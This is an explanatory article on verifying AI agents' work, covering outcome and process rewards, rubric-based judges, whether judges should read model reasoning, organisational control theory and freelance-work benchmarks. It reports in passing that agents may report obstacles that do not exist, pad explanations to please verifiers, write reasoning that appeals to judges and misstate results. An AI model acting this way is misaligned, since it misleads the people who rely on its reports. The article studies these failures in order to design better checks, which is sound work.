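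Suppose a user asks an agent to put a particular product in their shopping cart. The agent finds the product, but the shop requires a login that the user hasn't supplied, so the agent reports this and stops. It gets full marks for process but fails on outcome.

An outcome reward alone would give this agent the same score as one that never looked for the product. If the login page blocked every attempt in a group, GRPO would get no training signal. A process reward alone would count the task as a success although the cart is empty, and training could then reinforce reports of obstacles that don't exist. The verifier guards against this by giving screenshots priority over the agent's account. It also deducts points if the agent gives up after one failed attempt.

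Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their improvement in agreement with people to better rubrics. A model writes the rubric for each task, and early versions included requirements that users had not asked for. In one task, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville and some songs by the performers. The early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three criteria, it earned 5 of 6 and passed.

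Another fault was that rubrics deducted points several times for one mistake. An agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The improved rubric deducts points only for the wrong name, though the outcome is still a failure. The rubric's author must also not see the agent's work, because when one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.

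Rosset and colleagues compare the verifier with people using *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.6. Two annotators hired by the company Browserbase labelled each of 106 runs, first without seeing the verifier's verdict and then again after reading it.

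| Agreement (kappa) | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier and people, before they saw its verdict | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Verifier and people, afterwards | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| People with each other, before | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| People with each other, afterwards | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The independent labels support this for process but not for outcomes, where the verifier's agreement with people (0.39) is well below people's agreement with each other (0.57). The paper's main figure for outcomes on these runs, 0.58, uses the labels people gave after reading the verdict.

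On another 140 runs, which the researchers' own staff labelled, kappa was 0.64 for outcomes and 0.59 for process. These runs are also a less independent test, because the team had used them to develop the verifier.

The annotators' first labels weren't always right either. After reading the verifier's reasons, they changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure in line with its verdict. Some of these changes were clear corrections. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions. It applied the right filters but overlooked a cheaper car in the results. The first labels therefore probably understate the verifier's accuracy, but the revised labels can't show how often its explanation persuaded annotators to accept a wrong verdict.

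The Universal Verifier is strict. It passed 5% of the runs that annotators had independently failed, but it failed 62% of those they had passed. Older judges were far more lenient. The model judge built into the WebVoyager benchmark gives an agent based on GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6%, compared with 71.0% on the Universal Verifier's outcome score. Giving the older judge a newer model cut its false passes on the 140 runs from 45% to 10% of failed runs, but raised its false fails from 24% to 44% of successful ones.

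### Whether the judge should read the reasoning

The Universal Verifier needs a record of the agent's actions because the final screen may not show how the agent got there. For written answers, developers must decide whether a judge should also see the model's reasoning. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested this with versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B. Each version judged its own attempts, once from the final answer alone and once with the full reasoning. The paper scored these verdicts against the true results.

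Each pair in the table gives the judging score from the answer alone, then the score with the reasoning.

| Training of the model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 72.9 / 91.8 | 84.4 / 95.7 | 81.6 / 72.3 |
| Then RLVR on instruction following | 83.8 / 90.4 | 82.4 / 91.6 | 87.4 / 61.6 |
| Then RLVR on agent tasks | 76.7 / 95.3 | 91.6 / 99.4 | 85.1 / 88.5 |
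| Then RLVR on five subjects together | 86.7 / 86.2 | 72.3 / 76.1 | 80.5 / 27.5 |

Reading the reasoning usually helped judges in mathematics and code and usually hurt them in instruction following. In mathematics, a judge given only a final answer, such as 12, has to solve the problem again to check it, while a judge that is also given the derivation can look for a line that doesn't follow.

Instruction-following tasks set requirements such as a length limit or exactly three bullet points, and any mistake is visible in the response. A model may write "I will output exactly three bullet points" in its reasoning and then output four. A judge that relies on the stated plan can pass that response. *To Mix or To Merge* calls this an intent-execution gap.

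This explanation can't account for everything in the last column. The model trained on all five subjects followed the instructions correctly in 93.5% of its attempts. If its judging score is the share of those attempts that it judged correctly, then 72.5% of its verdicts were wrong, but at most 6.5% could have been false passes. Most of its errors must have been rejections of good responses, which excessive trust in a plan wouldn't cause. For the model trained only on worked examples, which followed instructions correctly 79.5% of the time, false passes could explain most of the errors.

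The experiment also has each model judge its own work. A model that made a mistake in a derivation may well repeat it when checking, so a different judge might benefit more from the reasoning. And the model trained on agent tasks judged better with the reasoning in all three columns. The researchers suggest that it learned to monitor its own steps because it had to respond to the results of its tool calls.

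People can also confuse the plan with the result. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators at first gave too much credit to an agent asked to list some neighbourhood maps. The agent had reached the right page and extracted the names, but it never gave them to the user. The annotator had read the agent's record, which made the work look nearly finished.

Reasoning helps a judge who can check its statements against something the writer doesn't control, such as the rules of algebra or a saved screenshot. A judge who accepts a statement about the result without examining the result can be persuaded by a false claim. In another run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the page the agent had opened gave 2.8%. The agent's account was orderly and precise, and only a comparison with the screenshot revealed the mistake. The Universal Verifier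 scores each run once from the agent's text alone and once with screenshots, so that differences between the scores draw attention to unsupported claims.

For many instructions, the best judge is a program rather than a model. A program can count bullet points or check whether a file has the required format, and statements of good intentions don't affect its result. Where a requirement needs judgement, the judge could assess the response before it sees the reasoning. If the judge sees the reasoning during training, the model being trained may also learn to write reasoning that appeals to judges, as Kim and colleagues' chess model did.

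### Facts and opinions in a rubric

As Gunjal and colleagues say, their formula includes answer checks as a special case, but it doesn't specify how to determine whether a response meets a criterion. A program can test whether a memo gives an invoice total as $4,310, but whether the memo explains the dispute clearly depends on the reader. A rubric with both criteria combines a fact and an opinion into one score, which doesn't show how much came from each.

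The objection that rubrics replace facts with opinions is strongest when there is a fact to check. Whether paracetamol is safe in any amount is a factual question, but a judge that scores a response for general medical quality may never check what the response says about it. Clarity and tone can't be checked against a fact, so the standard is the opinion of a client or an expert, and GDPval shows how much experts can differ.

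In training, it matters more whether a model can change the verdict without improving the work. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. A rubric extends checking when it breaks a vague demand into claims that a judge can settle with a source document, a calculation or a screenshot. If it only divides one impression into several smaller ones, the judge may become more consistent, but a model can still learn what the judge scores highly. The rubric-trained model that lost when judges did not use the rubric is good evidence of this danger.

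Adding up criteria can also let strengths make up for a fatal flaw. AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects, reports both the share of criteria a model meets and the share of tasks on which it meets them all. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria but met every one on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Even a capable model can have a gap this large, since a model with an 84% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria would meet all 20 only about 3% of the time.

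In some tests, one serious error outweighs everything else. IBTimes UK reports that Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, gives zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. Under that rule, the long response about warfarin would score 0 and the short one would keep its 0.9. But the judge would first have to find the false sentence by checking every claim in both pages.

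## Which kinds of work allow which check

Employers also have to decide whether to judge work by its results or by how people do it. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) compared two departments of a parts distribution company. The 22 people in the purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. About 1,400 people worked in the warehouse, which stored the items and sent them to customers.

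Ouchi attributed the difference to how managers checked the work. A buyer asked three or four manufacturers for a price and didn't need to know how they made the part. In the warehouse, a foreman watched people pick and pack, asked why they did a job a particular way, and looked at each worker's output at the end of the day. Watching people takes more time than comparing prices, but the staff numbers are weak evidence of this because moving boxes takes more people than placing orders. Managers also made up a slightly larger share of the staff in purchasing, which relied on prices, than in the warehouse (about 14% versus 11%).

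To judge people by results, a manager has to be able to measure the results. To judge them by their behaviour, the manager has to know which behaviour produces good results. Ouchi gives an example of each combination:

- In a tin-can plant, engineers know exactly which steps turn metal into cans. If the workers and machines follow those steps, nobody has to look at the cans.
- In a fashion boutique, nobody can write down what makes a good buyer. But the owner can measure each buyer's sales and profit margin, and how far the shop had to cut the price of leftover dresses.
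- In the Apollo moon programme, engineers could specify every step, and the capsule either came back or it didn't. Hundreds of controllers watched the steps because a single failure would have cost too much.
- In a company's research laboratory, nobody can specify the steps to a breakthrough, and its value may take 10 to 50 years to become clear.

The laboratory chooses its scientists carefully and relies on their long training and on customs such as seminars and publishing to keep them working towards the right goals. Ouchi calls this *clan* control.

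In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies in a similar way, by whether managers can see what their staff do each day and whether they can see what effect it has. In a *production* organisation, such as a tax office, they can see both. An army at war is a *craft* organisation, because commanders can't watch every soldier but can see who holds the hill. The same army in peacetime is *procedural*, because officers can inspect the drills but can't tell whether the army would win a war. Schools and police patrols are *coping* organisations, where both are hard to see. A head teacher, for example, sees few lessons and can't easily tell what pupils gained from them.

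| Can someone check the result? | Can someone check the steps? | Ouchi's example | Wilson's type | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Apollo programme | Production | Formally specified proofs and programs |
| Yes | Hardly | Fashion boutique | Craft | Speed of code, a game, whether a molecule binds |
| Poorly | Yes | Tin-can plant | Procedural | A single diagnosis, legal research, an audit |
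| No, or only after years | Hardly | Research laboratory | Coping | Company strategy, choice of a research question |

There is a little evidence that such categories are useful. *Measuring organization* (2013) compared three ways of classifying US state environmental agencies by how well they accounted for air quality. Wilson's classification had some advantages, and the most commonly used one may have been the weakest. But air quality is unusually easy to measure, so the result is weak evidence about schools or the police.

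### How AI systems differ from employees

Wilson and Ouchi both wrote about checking the steps, but Wilson was concerned with whether managers can see the work, and Ouchi with whether they know what good work looks like. The difference is small for a tin-can plant but large for an AI agent. A computer can record every command the agent runs, so the agent's actions are nearly always visible. But someone could read ten thousand commands from an agent looking for a research idea and still not know which were sensible. The agent's written reasoning also may not be what led to its actions.

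It is often easier to judge work by its results when an AI does it than when a person does. A developer can run a model on the same task thousands of times to average out luck, provided each attempt is quick and a failure does no harm, whereas a boutique can't have a buyer choose the same season's dresses a thousand times. This can reverse the choice that Apollo's engineers made. A developer can train a control system on whether a simulated capsule lands, because a simulated capsule can crash as often as necessary. Once the system flies a real capsule, a crash does as much harm as it would have in 1969, so someone will want to check the steps again.

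Clan control transfers poorly to AI models. Ouchi notes that it requires deeply shared values and doesn't work with high staff turnover. Medical training tests would-be doctors for years on their integrity as well as their skill. Developers can train a model on what good doctors have written, but a model that writes like a conscientious doctor may not act like one, and its developer may replace it within months. A model's bad habit also affects more people than a single doctor's, because every copy of the model has it.

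### Results that are easy to measure

For formally specified proofs and programs, checking the steps of the formal proof also checks the result. AlphaProof's olympiad performance is good evidence that a model can learn from such exact checks, but only for problems that somebody has already stated exactly.

The speed of a piece of code is hard to predict but easy to measure by running the code and timing it. An engineer who reads two versions of a program may not know which is faster, because that depends on details such as how the processor fetches data from memory.

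In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The company reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix calculation used in training its Gemini models by an average of 23% compared with rules written by its engineers, which cut total training time by 1%. These are the company's own figures, but they show that a system can improve on expert work without an expert approving its reasoning. The tests have to check correctness as well as speed, because otherwise the system could select fast programs that return wrong answers.

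Chemists are in a similar position when they look for a molecule that binds to a protein. Good arguments for a design often fail in the laboratory, where a measurement gives a clear answer. In the simplest case, the share of the protein's binding sites that a molecule fills is

c / (c + K)

where c is the concentration of the free molecule and K, the dissociation constant, is the concentration that fills half the sites. At 90 nanomolar, a molecule with a K of 10 nanomolar fills 90% of the sites, while one with a K of 10,000 fills less than 1%.

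Binding to a protein is only the first step toward a medicine that helps patients. Finding out whether the molecule is safe and effective takes years of trials. The same molecule therefore belongs in different rows of the table, depending on whether the specification is "binds to this protein" or "cures this disease".

### Why professions check the steps

Suppose a doctor diagnoses a patient's chest pain as indigestion and sends him home, and he feels fine the next day. The doctor may have been right, or the patient may have had a minor heart problem that passed. If the doctor never ordered a heart trace, a colleague can criticise that whatever happened afterwards. A patient can also die after a diagnosis that was reasonable given the test results.

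A longer record helps less than one might expect. Suppose one method succeeds in 60% of cases and another in 55%, and someone wants to tell them apart by their results. The usual standards are a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of cases needed for each method is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

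The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The two products measure how much chance affects each method's results, and 0.05 is the difference between the success rates. A doctor who saw ten such patients a week would need almost three years to collect enough cases for one method. If the success rates were 60% and 40%, about 95 cases for each method would be enough.

Extra cases reduce the effect of luck, but they don't make an unfair comparison fair. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, points out that a hospital's recovery rate may reflect its patients' habits more than its care. Likewise, the police can't assume they deserve credit when the number of murders falls. The calculation above works only if the two methods get similar cases. Researchers can arrange this by assigning patients at random, but a busy clinic usually can't.

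In medicine, researchers compare the results of treatments across thousands of patients, and guideline writers turn the findings into recommended steps. A colleague can then check whether a doctor took those steps with one patient. That check is only as good as the research behind the steps. In policing, such research is often missing. Wilson notes that police forces rely instead on measures such as response times and arrest rates, which may be unrelated to crime or public order.

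In legal research, a lawyer might ask for past cases that support a client's claim. If the client later loses, the cause may be a bad witness rather than bad research. But anyone with a law library can look up each citation to see whether the case exists, whether it supports the point, and whether a later court has overruled it. To find a decisive case that the researcher missed, though, the checker has to do some of the research again.

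Auditors give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair. If no scandal follows, either the accounts were fair or nobody found the error. Inspectors therefore read the auditor's file to see, for example, whether the auditor asked the bank to confirm the company's balance and compared a sample of invoices with delivery records. But a bank letter is much weaker evidence if it reached the auditor through the company, which could have forged it, and an inspector who only checks that the file contains a letter won't notice how it arrived.

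Judging the risk of bias in medical trials is similar to the work of these professions, because nobody can observe how far a flawed design distorted one trial's result. Pronesti and colleagues trained a model to make these judgments in 2026. Rewarding its answers to the checklist as well as its verdicts made it more accurate and made the verdicts more consistent with those answers. This is evidence that step checks can help where a profession has already agreed on the steps. It doesn't show that trials rated "low risk" give truer results, because a verdict counted as right if it matched the reviewers' verdict.

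### When the accepted steps rule out a better one

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a five-game match of go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge of the board, where professionals rarely play at that stage. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play put the probability that a human would choose it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

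AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. If professionals had scored each move instead, training would probably have discouraged moves like this one.

A single win doesn't prove that the move was good, since a stronger player can win despite a mistake. AlphaGo's four wins in five games against Lee Sedol, a top professional, are better evidence for training on results. But that training also left blind spots. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also estimated a human would play with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo then played badly and lost.

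A Go program can try strange moves in self-play because losing a practice game does almost no harm. A hospital can't let a system try treatments that no doctor would approve to see which patients recover. It can run a trial of one unfamiliar treatment with patients who consent, and change its guidelines if the treatment works. But a trial is much slower than self-play, and somebody has to think the treatment promising enough to test. A treatment that looks as odd to doctors as AlphaGo's move 37 did to Go players might never be tested.

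### Results that take years

If a company's managers decide to enter a new country, profits five years later will depend on that decision, but also on rivals, exchange rates and the people who carry it out. Nobody can rerun those years without the decision. The board can check the plan's population figures and tax rates, but not whether accurate figures and sensible arguments will lead to a profit. Chief executives accordingly score low on the index in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), for which language models rated how feasible it would be to train AI on each job's tasks.

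Experienced people judge this kind of work by reading it, as they did with Claude Opus 4.1's products in GDPval. If one of those products had been a plan for a new market, the rating would have shown whether an expert found it convincing after an hour or so, but not whether it would make money.

Choosing a research question is similar. The model behind OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts worked on problems that OpenAI gave it, so its proofs provide very little evidence about whether it could have picked questions worth answering.

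When a result is hard to check because it is broad or slow to arrive, people can sometimes check a smaller or earlier one instead. Wilson advised the police to stop looking for a city-wide measure of success and to pick problems in single neighbourhoods, such as a bar with frequent fights. They could count emergency calls from the address and survey residents by telephone before and after they acted. He expected such measures to sometimes conflict with the city's crime rate. A company could sell its product in one town before selling it nationwide, and a developer could train a model on forecasts that can be checked within weeks.

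But the nearer result may mislead. When the police clear one street, trouble can move to the next, although Wilson thought that usually much less than all of it moves. A town that likes the product may be unlike the rest of the country, and skill at forecasting next month's sales may not carry over to forecasting the next decade's.

### When a check covers only part of the job

Most jobs have some parts that are easy to check and some that aren't. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when an employer rewards only the parts it can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as encouraging curiosity.

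In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which a test measures with some random error, and t₂ into higher-level thinking, which nobody can measure. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each point on the test. Teachers are assumed to do some work without a bonus. If the school wants both kinds of effort, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

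B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from slightly more effort on each kind of teaching. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome one becomes when the teacher puts more effort into the other. r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the size of the test's random error.

If B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1 and the test has no error, the formula reduces to α = 1 − C₁₂, where α is the bonus rate. If the two kinds of teaching don't interfere with each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the rate should be 1. If they partly compete and C₁₂ is 0.5, the rate should be 0.5. If they compete completely, C₁₂ is 1 and there should be no bonus, even though the test is accurate. If basic skills make higher-level thinking easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the rate should be above 1.

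Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to builders who renovate homes. A client can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without that attention, and each hour spent on speed is an hour lost to care. Any bonus for speed then draws all the builder's effort away from care, so a fixed fee is best. Real builders have reputations to protect, so a small bonus wouldn't make them abandon care. Still, this trade-off may be one reason bonuses for finishing on time are more common in commercial construction, where buyers can more easily specify and monitor quality.

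They also cite research finding that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory but could have other causes. As an example of outright cheating, they mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own rating.

In *Getting better but feeling worse?*, Gregory (2000) makes a similar complaint about New Zealand's public service. Its reforms separated the services departments deliver from the effects on society. The services are usually measurable, but the effects often aren't. Gregory argues that this separation encouraged officials to concentrate on delivering the services. Citing Wilson, he doubts it makes sense to manage social work or probation like a production line. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure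 how much effort shifted toward delivering services.

Partial checks affect an AI model much as they affect a human worker, even though the model doesn't get tired or want a bonus. Arunkumar and colleagues' model, for example, padded its explanations with irrelevant reasons when the verifier ignored them. The counterpart of C₁₂ is whether training on the checked part helps or harms the rest. Under outcome rewards, the reasoning improved in Wen and colleagues' training run but got worse in Kim and colleagues' chess experiments. A developer can find out which is happening by having people grade a sample of the unchecked part before and after training.

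Fixed pay has no direct equivalent in reinforcement learning, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from equal rewards. A developer who can't check an essential part of some work can leave that work out of reinforcement learning and rely on what the model learned from examples, much as the client relies on a builder who takes some care without a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs by how measurable the tasks are, so that one worker has strong incentives to do the easily measured tasks and another has weak incentives to do the rest. A developer could strongly reward one model for writing code that passes its tests, and leave the judgment of whether the code is readable to a person or to a second model that isn't rewarded for passing tests. This works if the tasks are separate. They aren't in a legal memo, where each sentence must be both accurate and clear.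 Rewriting a sentence for clarity can introduce an error, so someone has to check the citations again.

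## Whether AI progress follows checkability

If some parts of a job are easier to check than others, one might expect AI to get good at those parts first. The best-known version of this claim is the "verifier's law" that Wei proposed in July 2025. It has two halves. The ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training:

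- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A developer can check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check is closely tied to the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions to the same problem.

One of Wei's examples is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can quickly confirm that the 11 fit without overlapping and rank solutions by the size of the outer hexagon. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this kind. Wei points out that its method doesn't have to work on any other problem, because solving one unsolved problem can be valuable enough by itself.

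Andrej Karpathy's version, which Willison quoted in November 2025, is about how far an AI can practise a task. He says the task must be *resettable* (the AI can start a new attempt), *efficient* (it can make many attempts), and *rewardable* (an automatic process can score each attempt).

The two versions can conflict when a task is easy to check but takes a lot of time and materials to practice. Anyone can see within seconds whether a soufflé has risen, but a robot learning to bake one would use eggs and most of an hour on every attempt. Wei also thinks fast repetition explains why AI has progressed faster in the digital world than in the physical one, but his five properties describe only the check.

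### What would count against the claim

The words "possible to solve" make the second half of Wei's law hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on the task being impossible. This defense fails for tasks that people already do every day. If one of those tasks had all five properties and developers had trained models on it for years without success, that would be strong evidence against the law. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem with the five properties "in the next few years", which gives the law a rough deadline.

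Fast progress on tasks that are hard to check would count against the first half. Nobody can test whether the relationship is literally "proportional", because neither checkability nor ease of training has an agreed unit, but researchers can test whether AI tends to learn easier-to-check tasks first. Karpathy claims that verifiability is the *most* predictive feature. He would be wrong if something else predicted progress better, such as the amount of training data or how much money developers spent on a task.

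Experiments by Chen, He and Zhao provide a small piece of evidence against a strict version of the claim that AI progress follows checkability. Some hard problems stayed nearly unsolved after training, although the answer check was as good as it was for the problems the models learned. An exact check wasn't enough for these small models, though larger ones might have learned more.

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence considerably, because if hard-to-check tasks rarely get a popular benchmark, there is little record of whether progress on them was fast or slow.

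### Mathematics and freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is one of the few long-running tests of work that people have to judge. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animations, music and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a person took 28.9 hours on average to finish one, although half took 11.5 hours or less.

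An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its product with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

| Reported | Best agent so far | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
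| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put it at 16.1%, a first result based on 218 of the 240 projects. The November figure comes from the 10 November ranking, as reported in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

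Comparing scores in mathematics and freelance work on the same date is a bit unfair, because FrontierMath came out about a year before the RLI and was also nearly unsolved at first. Until this summer, that comparison looked like strong support for Wei, because OpenAI's models had more or less saturated the company's mathematics benchmarks, including problems as hard as FrontierMath's, while the best agent on the RLI still failed five projects in six. But models took roughly two years to go from solving almost none of these mathematics problems to solving nearly all of them, and scores on freelance work have risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over one year.

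According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety describes the trend as a doubling every three months. Welingelichte Kringen rightly adds that a percentage can't keep doubling. The trend also depends heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. Without it, the rise since July would have been about 5 points, since Claude Opus 5.5 was second in November with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%.

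Progress on exactly checked work hasn't stopped either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, while Claude agents had needed eleven days in August. This isn't a clean measure of improvement, because a second formalisation may be easier than the first and elapsed time depends on how many copies of a model work at once. But the result makes it harder to argue that freelance work is simply catching up while AI progress in mathematics has stopped.

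Another test from November had less favourable results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Both results can be right, because a freelance client who accepts a logo and an employer who relies on a colleague want different things.

### What else separates the two tests

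A mathematics problem is usually a page of text with a short answer, while an RLI project can involve dozens of file types and may require an agent to operate a 3D design program by looking at screenshots and clicking. Low RLI scores might therefore reflect difficulty interpreting images and using software rather than the lack of an exact check.

The causes of failure that Scale Labs lists for the early agents support this. Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality, with work that looked amateurish or childlike, which usually takes a person to judge. But 35.7% were incomplete, for instance because a video stopped too early or files were missing, and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. (A project could fail for more than one reason.) A program can measure the length of a video or test whether a file opens, so the early agents were also failing at things that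 are very easy to check.

Task length is a less convincing explanation. On the RLI, a model's success rate doesn't fall as the time a person needed goes up. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't report a time horizon for these projects. METR uses that measure for software, and it depends on longer tasks being harder. Models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they struggled to transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly.

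Music transcription fits the verifier's law poorly. It is about as checkable as creative work gets, but AI models still could not do it in July. A developer can take any written score, have a program play it, and ask a model to recover the notes from the recording. This produces as many exercises as needed, each with an exact answer key, although recordings of real bands are messier.

Models may do badly at a checkable task because developers haven't trained them on it much. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach summarises a talk in which Karpathy says that users are "slightly at the mercy" of what the labs put into the training mix. His example is chess, which GPT-4 played far better than GPT-3.5. Checkability can explain why a developer who decides to improve a model's chess is likely to succeed, but it can't explain the timing of this improvement, because chess was just as easy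 to check before it.

Karpathy's claim then means that checkable tasks are easier for developers to improve AI on. Which of these tasks AI improves at first depends on what developers choose to work on. Dubach takes Karpathy to mean that AI will eventually be able to automate everything and that verifiability mainly determines the order. The chess example suggests that verifiability doesn't fully determine the order.

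The early successes on the RLI also fit poorly with the idea that AI progress follows checkability. They were mostly in sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos, advertisements, reports and finding data. Vocal separation has an exact check, because a developer can mix a singer with a band and compare the model's output with the original recordings, but logos have no such check. Welingelichte Kringen adds that programming often goes wrong, though software is one of the easiest kinds of work to test. I wouldn't put much weight on this pattern, since a 2.5% success rate on 240 projects is only six successes.

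The rise in scores also reflects both better models and better working conditions. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to use. Agents also had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor where needed, and a virtual computer with over 30 professional programs. A second agent, called a critic, inspected each product as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Measuring how much of the rise came from the models would require running an old model under the new conditions.

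### A judge that improves work but can't measure it

The critic is also a check, though it is learned and inexact. The Center for AI Safety found that it improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own work. A similar judge did badly as a replacement for human evaluators. The researchers adjusted its strictness so that it accepted about 3% of the older models' projects, as human evaluators had, and then applied it to two newer models.

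| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge had accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, about 65% of its acceptances would have been false passes. In one project of the kind the judge wrongly accepts, possibly one of these false passes, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a 3D model and a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in a design program and look around, which is one of the things AI agents are worst at.

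The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Ranking matters for training because GRPO only compares attempts with one another. But it is easier to tell a strong model from a weak one than to tell two attempts by the same model apart, so a good ranking of models doesn't guarantee a useful reward.

The human verdicts are also uncertain. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, but two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would fail almost everything. The same agreement would be much stronger evidence that the verdicts are reliable at an automation rate of 41%, where random verdicts would agree only about half the time.

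### Two tasks in AI research

Comparing tasks within one field removes some of the differences between fields. Anthropic gives its models code for training an AI model and asks them to make it run faster. An agent can check each change by timing the code, and keep it only if it helps. Anthropic reports that the best speed-up rose from about 3 times to 52 times in a year.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that is much harder to check. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

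Wei and Karpathy would predict this pattern, and neither unusual file formats nor poor vision explains it. However, two papers are a very small sample, and their authors may have judged the agents against their own approach. The tasks also differ in more than their checks. Somebody who speeds up a program knows from the start what counts as success, while a researcher has to decide which experiment would answer the question and when the evidence is good enough. A reliable check on the finished paper wouldn't make those decisions easier, although it would let a model practise them.

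The overall effect on AI research is much smaller than 52 times. METR assessed it in November 2026, and Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* gives the finding as roughly a doubling of the speed of Anthropic's AI progress, with many uncertainties. The two numbers measure different things, since the 52 refers to how fast a program runs and not how fast researchers work. But there is a simple reason to expect a gap of this sort. If AI makes a share f of the work take no time at all and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of

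1 / (1 − f)

When f is one half, the factor is 2. For the factor to reach 10, AI would have to do 90% of the work. If the remaining work consists of judgements that are hard to check, progress on the checkable half soon stops helping much. Nobody has shown that this is why the estimate is about 2, and AI might instead be making every part of the research somewhat faster.

### Rating jobs by how trainable they are

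Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink extend the question to the whole US economy. For their RL Feasibility Index, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, rate how feasible it would be to train a language model by reinforcement learning on each of 17,951 tasks. The tasks come from O*NET, an American database of what people do in 894 occupations.

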